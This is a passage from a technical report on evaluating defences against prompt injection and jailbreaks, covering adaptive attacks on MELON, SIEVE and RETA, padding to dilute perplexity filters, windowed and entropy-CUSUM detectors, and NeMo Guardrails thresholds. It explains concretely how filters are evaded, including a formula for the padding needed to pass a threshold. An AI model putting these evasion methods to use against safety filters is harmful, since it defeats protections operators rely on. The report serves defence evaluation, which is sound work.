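The attacker that reached 76% didn't know how MELON worked, but it searched against the defended system and could see what failed, so its result isn't filter-blind. The 19 points are therefore what a description of the defence adds to feedback from it. Feedback alone may have contributed more. The search succeeded in every case against the same agent with no defence, so its success rate fell by 24 points when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and that knowledge recovered 19 of them.

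Knowing the defence helped the attacker much less in a test of SIEVE, another defence for agents, which scores whether an action looks relevant and necessary to the user's task. *SIEVE* (2025) gave a language model the scoring policy, the decision threshold and a record of how the defence had handled the original injection, then had it rewrite each injection once. The attack success rate rose from 5.94% to 7.5%.

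SIEVE may well be harder to fool than MELON, but MELON's attacker could revise failed attempts, while SIEVE's had only one attempt per case. Giving SIEVE's rewriter a few hundred attempts per case would show how much of the low figure is due to the defence.

### Whether feedback makes an attack adaptive

*The Attacker Moves Second* gave its search the scores from PIGuard and PromptGuard but did not redesign the search for either detector. The search arguably counts as adaptive under the definition by Athalye and colleagues, because a detector's score is a kind of knowledge about the defence. But Tramèr and colleagues do not count attacks reused unchanged from earlier defences as adaptive, which seems to rule out any general-purpose search.

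The two definitions conflict less if we separate the algorithm from the text it produces. Unlike filter-blind GCG, a search that receives a detector's score produces different texts for different detectors. The texts will also change if the operator moves the threshold and the attacker runs the search again. This general algorithm therefore produces text adapted to each defence. The text matters more to someone judging a defence, because it is what reaches the model.

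How far the output can adapt depends on what the feedback contains. Suppose a perplexity filter rejects prompts that score above 1,000, and three successive versions of a prompt score 5,000, 3,000 and 1,200. An attacker who sees only the verdicts gets three rejections and may give up, while one who sees the scores knows that the prompt is close to passing.

If a perplexity filter uses a public model such as GPT-2, an attacker can compute the scores without feedback from the operator. The adapted attacks on the bigram filter did this with its token counts. MELON has no such score to compute, so a description of its mechanism gave the attacker useful information that the feedback hadn't.

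Evaluations differ on what makes an attack adaptive. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, calls its setting static because the attacker receives no feedback from the detector, and treats feedback-driven attackers as a separate problem. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) lets its adaptive attacker query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and see the defence's explanations, and it refines the attack separately for each defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) has a stricter protocol for testing monitors that check an agent's actions, in which the attacker must know the monitor's policy as well as optimise against it. The MELON result supports requiring this knowledge, since an evaluation based on feedback alone would have missed a fifth of the successful attacks.

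The looser usage makes it hard to weigh claims like the one in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's defence, RETA, trains a model on injections written by a simulated attacker that is rewarded for variety. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded against it less than 10% of the time. All six were black-box attacks, which use only the system's outputs. This is far better evidence than a test on fixed injections, but it doesn't cover an attacker who has studied how RETA works.

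### Can a program do the adapting?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Two of them, Tramèr and Carlini, also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, whose results count partly against that conclusion. A single search method there broke detectors, prompt-based defences and MELON without anyone writing a new algorithm for each. The paper itself concludes that automated evaluation can be effective but isn't robust.

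People still did much of the adapting. They chose which attack to use against each defence. For several defences they used reinforcement learning, which trains the attacking model on its successes, and they gave that model the methods section of each defence's paper. They also wrote three scoring rules for this training, one used only for Data Sentinel, a defence that checks that an input hasn't stopped a second model from repeating a secret key. The score for that attack had to reward both making the target do the wrong task and letting the second model repeat the key, with the second weighted 1.5 times as heavily. Choosing this weight is the same kind of design decision as choosing the weight of a perplexity penalty.

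The search can also exploit a badly chosen score. Against StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions inside data, the goal was to make the model print a particular phrase. The attacker found that repeating a string many times made the model likely to echo it, which scored highly but gave no information about the defence. The researchers therefore checked every attack by hand. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. People and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because there were hundreds of them and only one run of the search. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, one did better than the search, at 75%, and two did worse.

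Several 2026 projects build the automation into the test. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, starts from an injection already on the page. If that injection fails, one model reviews what the agent did and another rewrites it. The program tries different strategies so that it doesn't keep refining the same one. A defence's designers can run such a test even if they aren't skilled at breaking defences, so lack of that skill is no longer an excuse for using fixed injections.

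*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues from the 2025 results that any defence with a single mechanism will fall to an attacker who has access to gradients or to the detector's decisions, and that defenders should combine unrelated signals. It overstates part of the evidence by saying that the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded more than 90% of the time against all twelve defences. Against PIGuard, for one, the search succeeded 71% of the time. It also groups together two kinds of access that the experiments keep separate. Zhan and colleagues gave their attackers the full weights of the agent and the detectors, while the search behind the MELON figures used the system's responses. *The Attacker Moves Second* also reports that its attacks still got past several detectors working together.

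The strength of an automated attack depends on the model that runs it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used a series of increasingly capable Gemini models as attackers and found that the defending models resisted less as the attacker improved. Gemini 4 Argon was both the most resistant defender and the strongest attacker. When it was used to attack itself, about 13% of the attacks succeeded with 150 queries and 34% with the largest budget. The result of an automated adaptive test therefore goes out of date when a better model appears, even if the defence and the attacker's knowledge of it stay the same. Older results are also hard to check against newer ones because, according to the same paper, few of the earlier adaptive attacks come with an implementation that others can run.

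## When the filter changes: diluted averages, windows and entropy detectors

A test result can also go out of date when the operator changes the filter. Some adaptations exploit one way of calculating the score and fail when the operator calculates it differently. The simplest is padding a prompt with ordinary text.

### Diluting an average

Suppose a 30-token request has an average negative log-probability of 3 per token, and the 20-token suffix after it averages 9. The whole prompt averages 5.4, which is a perplexity of about 221. If the attacker adds 100 tokens of ordinary text that average 2, the mean falls to 3.13 and the perplexity to about 23. The suffix hasn't changed, so a window inside it still has a perplexity of about 8,100.

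Getting under a threshold $T$ may take much less padding than that. If a prompt of $N$ tokens averages $a$ and the padding averages $b$, the attacker needs

$$n = N\,\frac{a-\log T}{\log T-b}$$

extra tokens. In the example, 16 tokens are enough for a threshold of 100, and 39 for a threshold of 50.

Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, measured the effect on a real model. They trained a language model on suffixes that had worked at any point during GCG runs. It writes new suffixes for any request and can produce 200 in about four seconds. The attack counts as successful if any of its suffixes works. They then put a whole-prompt self-perplexity filter in front of Llama-2-7B, with the threshold set to the highest perplexity of any plain request.

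With 100 suffixes per request, the attack succeeded on 93% of the test requests without the filter and on none with it. When Liao and Sun padded the prompts with repeated text, the average perplexity fell from 4,158 to 69 and the attack succeeded on 80%. Padding therefore restored 86% of the success that the filter had removed. This comparison isolates the adaptation better than most experiments on perplexity filters do, because the suffix-writing model received the same plain requests and wrote the same number of suffixes in both runs. Using 400 suffixes raised the success rate to 98%, but that gain comes from extra attempts.

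The comparison with older attacks is less informative. GCG scored 0% under the same filter, but Liao and Sun didn't pad its prompts. They concede that GCG could also use padding, though they expect it to be less efficient. Without the filter, one version of GCG that tried 257 general-purpose suffixes on each request succeeded on 94% of the requests, so padding might well have brought it close to the new attack's success rate.

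The GCG runs do rule out one easier adaptation, which is to run an unmodified attack and submit any suffix that passes the filter. In another version of the test, Liao and Sun kept all of the roughly 192,000 suffixes that GCG tried for each request. About 12,000 suffixes worked for each request the attack broke, and none of these got past the filter. Many of them differed by only one token, so the number of independent attempts was far smaller.

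### Scoring the worst window

Padding doesn't help against a filter that scores short stretches separately. The filter in *LatentBreak* scores every stretch of $W$ consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result:

$$\mathrm{MaxPPL}_W(x) = \max_t\ \exp\left(-\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=0}^{W-1}\log p(x_{t+i}\mid x_{<t+i})\right)$$

The window is ten tokens long and moves one token at a time, so it eventually covers the whole of a ten-token suffix. Cutting the prompt into fixed chunks works less well because a chunk boundary can split the suffix. With the averages from the example above, a chunk of five suffix tokens and five request tokens averages 6, a perplexity of about 400, while the window covering the whole suffix has a perplexity of 8,100.

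The researchers set the threshold so that the filter would flag three of 600 harmless prompts, or 0.5%. That false-alarm rate is far lower than the roughly 9% of the windowed filter that Jain and colleagues tested. But the threshold depends on a few unusual texts, so the rate on new traffic could easily be two or three times as high.

The table gives success rates on Vicuna-13B for 159 HarmBench requests. All the filters have the same nominal false-alarm rate. The last column instead uses a version of Llama 3 retrained to break off harmful answers.

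| Attack | No filter | Whole-prompt average, scored by Vicuna | Worst window, scored by Vicuna | Worst window, scored by retrained Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 34.0% | 32.7% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| GCG | 89.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PRS | 84.9% | 84.9% | 66.0% | 3.1% |
| Genetic AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 0% |
| Word substitution | 74.8% | 64.2% | 73.0% | 66.7% |

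The second column shows dilution. PRS uses a template of about 500 tokens and a suffix of about 25, so the average hides the suffix completely. On Vicuna, switching to windows removed less than a quarter of PRS's success, and switching the scoring model removed nearly all the rest. On Llama-3-8B, the window alone cut PRS's success from 91.2% to 0%.

The choice of scoring model can even make the filter useless. With Gemma-7B as the scorer, GCG succeeded on an average of 30.7% of requests across 13 target models, the same as with no filter. This is probably because Gemma gives some harmless text very high perplexity, so the threshold has to be high too. The researchers chose the retrained Llama 3 after comparing 13 scorers on these same attacks, so the near-zero figures in the last column come from the best of the 13.

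### Why word substitution passed

*LatentBreak* introduces an attack that replaces words in the request one at a time, rather than adding a suffix or template. GPT-4o-mini proposes the alternatives. The attack keeps a replacement if it moves the target model's internal representation of the prompt closer to the average for harmless prompts and GPT-4o-mini judges that the meaning is intact. On Vicuna-13B, this lengthened the average prompt only from 19.9 to 21.1 tokens. The result is still a short English sentence, with no improbable stretch for a windowed filter to detect. For one example request, the worst window scored 85 before substitution and 127 after, compared with about 324,000 for GCG.

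Readable prompts don't always pass so easily. PAIR and TAP also produce plain prose, but the filter cut their success rates on Vicuna from 66.0% to 18.9% and from 70.0% to 14.5%. Length is probably part of the reason, because a single failing window blocks the whole prompt. A 20-token prompt has 11 windows, while TAP's prompts average 149 tokens and have about 140. Averaging over the whole prompt instead works against short prompts, which have little text to offset an odd word. On Llama-3-8B, the average-based filter cut word substitution's success rate from 28.3% to 10.7%, while the windowed filter with the same scoring model cut it only to 20.8%.

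The program never measures perplexity during its search. Its designers wanted natural prompts, so they had perplexity filters in mind, but the search itself is filter-blind in this report's terms. They suggest that a perplexity penalty might improve its results further.

The other attacks in the table were not adapted to the filter either, so word substitution may look better than it is. On Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 8.2% of requests under the filter, compared with 0% for PRS. But Boreiko and colleagues had already adapted PRS to a windowed self-perplexity filter on that model and reached 62%. Adapted PRS is therefore the attack to compare word substitution against, although it might do worse here because their filter had a different window and a more lenient threshold.

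### A running sum of entropy

Windows have a weakness of their own, since each one is judged alone. A suffix can keep every window slightly unusual without letting any of them exceed the threshold. In 2026, Alshaalan and Rodrigues proposed CPD Online, a detector that adds up small deviations along the prompt. It uses the entropy of the model's next-token prediction:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v\mid x_{<t})\log p(v\mid x_{<t})$$

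If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is 0.17. Unlike perplexity, entropy doesn't depend on which token comes next.

Typical entropy differs between models, so the detector needs a baseline. It takes this from the system prompt, which is the same for every request. The baseline $\mu$ is the median entropy over the system prompt. The scale $\sigma$ is the median distance from $\mu$, multiplied by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. Each token of the user's message then gets a standardised value $Z_t = (H_t-\mu)/\sigma$, and the detector keeps a running total:

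$$W_t = \max(0,\ W_{t-1}+Z_t-k)$$

It raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. This is a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test for lasting shifts, which E. S. Page published in 1954. The constant $k$, an allowance subtracted at every step, is zero in the main experiments.

In the following invented example, $\mu$ is 2.0, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $h$ is 6. The request has four tokens and the suffix begins at the fifth.

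| Token | Entropy | Standardised value | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 8 | 1.9 | −0.2 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 6.8 |

The alarm sounds at token 9, although no single value in the suffix exceeds 2. The detector estimates that the suffix began at token 4, just after the sum was last zero at token 3. This is one token too early. With $k = 0.5$, the sum would have reached only 3.9 by token 9 and the alarm would not have sounded.

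Padding works poorly against this rule. Low-entropy text before the suffix can only bring the sum back to zero, so it can't offset the suffix in advance, and text after the alarm can't cancel it. But the sum can also rise gradually over a long message, even if the message is harmless. If the standardised values average only 0.1, a hundred tokens add 10 to the sum.

### How well CPD Online did

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 attack prompts and 1,012 benign ones. The attacks came from GCG, BEAST, Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN, a version of the genetic AutoDAN, and AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write fluent suffixes. The benign prompts were half multilingual questions and half instructions. The researchers sampled them to match the spread of perplexities in the three most fluent attacks, so whole-prompt perplexity could hardly separate the two groups.

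AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, so 0.5 is no better than chance. F1 weighs missed attacks and false alarms equally. On Llama-2-7B, CPD Online reached an AUROC of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.77 and 0.74 for the best windowed perplexity filter. The test set was split evenly between attacks and benign prompts, so a detector that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.67, which makes the F1 scores less impressive than they look. CPD Online's advantage in F1 also varied between the six models tested and almost vanished on Vicuna-7B, where a perplexity filter with a one-token window had a higher AUROC.

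The paper's abstract reports that 79.6% of the detector's triggers fell inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for the windowed filters. The 79.6% is a share of all prompts that triggered the detector, including benign prompts, which have no suffix. Benign prompts made up the other 20.4%, so when the detector flagged an attack, it practically always did so inside the suffix.

Combined with the F1 score, that breakdown implies the detector caught about 84% of attacks and flagged about 22% of benign prompts. On a smaller, separately built set of prompts, the researchers report rates of 84% and 29%. Their benign prompts were deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic might cause fewer false alarms, but these false-alarm rates are far too high for blocking prompts outright. If one prompt in a hundred were an attack, a 22% rate would mean about 25 false alarms for every attack caught.

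The researchers recommend using the detector as a first stage that decides which prompts go to Llama Guard. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, this cut calls to the first version of Llama Guard by 42% with no loss in F1. The share of attacks caught fell from 85% to 82%, but precision improved enough to offset the drop.

Entropy may not be the most important part of an entropy detector. In a comparison on Llama-2-7B, the same running sum had an F1 of 0.82 with entropy and 0.87 with ordinary token loss, the quantity behind perplexity. With one-token windows instead of a running sum, the scores were 0.70 with entropy and 0.73 with token loss. Most of the improvement therefore comes from adding up evidence along the prompt, so an operator might do better to keep using token loss and change how the filter combines the values.

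The advantage also disappeared when the researchers chose the threshold without one type of attack and tested on that type. Average F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49 for CPD Online and between 0.47 and 0.51 for the best windows. The scores are low partly because each test had at most 312 attacks against 1,012 benign prompts, which gives false alarms more weight. This imbalance doesn't explain why the advantage disappeared, because it was the same for both kinds of detector.

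### What an adaptive test of CPD Online would need

None of the 1,012 attacks was designed to account for the entropy sum. Some GCG suffixes had a second objective, but it was to evade Llama Guard. The researchers mention that attackers might design suffixes to keep entropy shifts small, but they didn't test this. The AUROC of 0.88 therefore measures the detector's performance against attackers who don't know about it.

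A test of how well this detector resists informed attackers should start by stating whether the attacker knows the model's weights, the system prompt, $k$ and $h$. The system prompt matters more than usual, because an attacker without it can calculate the entropies but not the baseline. The evaluator could measure how much protection its secrecy provides by testing one attacker who has the system prompt and one who doesn't. An attacker who sees only whether a prompt was flagged is a third case, and a result for one of these attackers shouldn't be assumed to hold for the others.

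Each attack then needs the filter-blind, filter-aware and unfiltered runs of the four-way comparison described earlier, all on the same budget. Equal budgets are easier to arrange here than with most filters, because a white-box attack already runs the model over the prompt to calculate its loss, and that run also produces the entropies. The evaluator should also count an attempt as a success only if the prompt avoids an alarm and gets a harmful answer. Alshaalan and Rodrigues measured only detection, and they used the same user messages for all six models, so some of the attacks may not have worked on the model being tested.

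Testing a CUSUM detector with one search method isn't enough, because the attack may fail only because the search is poor. For example, a penalty on average entropy would suit the detector's running sum as poorly as Jain and colleagues' penalty suited their windowed filter. A fair test would include at least one search that penalises the actual CUSUM score and one that rejects any candidate whose score exceeds the threshold. It would also include a method that rewrites whole sentences, since swapping single tokens may be a bad way to find text with steady entropy.

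The filter-aware run also needs a control that adapts the same attack, with the same effort, to a different filter such as windowed perplexity. The figures below are invented.

| Run | Success under the entropy detector |
|---|---|
| Filter-blind | 15% |
| Adapted to windowed perplexity | 35% |
| Adapted to the entropy sum | 60% |

Without the control, an evaluator would attribute all 45 points to knowledge of the entropy detector. The control shows that an attacker who doesn't know about the detector can gain 20 of them, perhaps because any fluent suffix has steadier entropy. Padding, by contrast, recovers most of an attack's success under a whole-prompt average but should recover almost nothing under a sliding window.

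The evaluator should set the threshold on benign text before seeing any attacks, then repeat the test at several thresholds, running a new search for filter-aware attacks at each one. The main results for CPD Online instead use the threshold $h$ that gives the best F1 on known attacks, which would change with the proportion of attacks in the data.

Every success rate needs the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts at the same threshold beside it. For this detector, the harmless sample should include long messages, because the sum can drift. It should also include code and text in several languages, where the model's entropy may differ from that of an English system prompt. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 0.5% to within about a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes some 80,000 harmless prompts.

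### Perplexity checks in NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA still offered the two perplexity checks in NeMo Guardrails in June 2026, though operators have to switch them on. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes how the company chose the default thresholds. NVIDIA intends the checks only for English and warns that other languages and program code will cause significantly more false alarms.

One check measures the perplexity of a prompt's beginning and end, so text elsewhere in the prompt can't easily dilute the score. NVIDIA reports that it catches 49 of 50 GCG prompts and wrongly flags 0.04% of harmless ones. But the threshold, 1845.65, is the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 prompts, so the choice of threshold determined the detection rate. That rate is weak evidence of how well the check would catch new GCG prompts, and no evidence of how well it would catch attacks adapted to it.

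The other check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is above 89.79. This flags long, fluent text, which is typical of handwritten jailbreaks. NVIDIA reports that it catches 31.19% of jailbreaks in a mixed collection, with false alarms on 7.44% of the other prompts. Padding that lowers a prompt's average perplexity raises this score. In the example at the start of this section, the extra 100 tokens triple the prompt's length and cut its perplexity to about a tenth, so the score rises almost thirtyfold. If length means characters, at about four per token, the score goes from 0.9 to 26, which still passes. An attacker who faces both checks has to keep the ends of the prompt fluent without making the whole too long. A short, natural prompt, like those from word substitution, can easily do both.

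NVIDIA presents the checks as a fast, low-compute alternative to having a language model inspect every prompt. They take roughly a tenth of a second on a graphics processor. The toolkit also supports a detector trained on jailbreak examples, which NVIDIA's *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect* describes as ready for commercial use.
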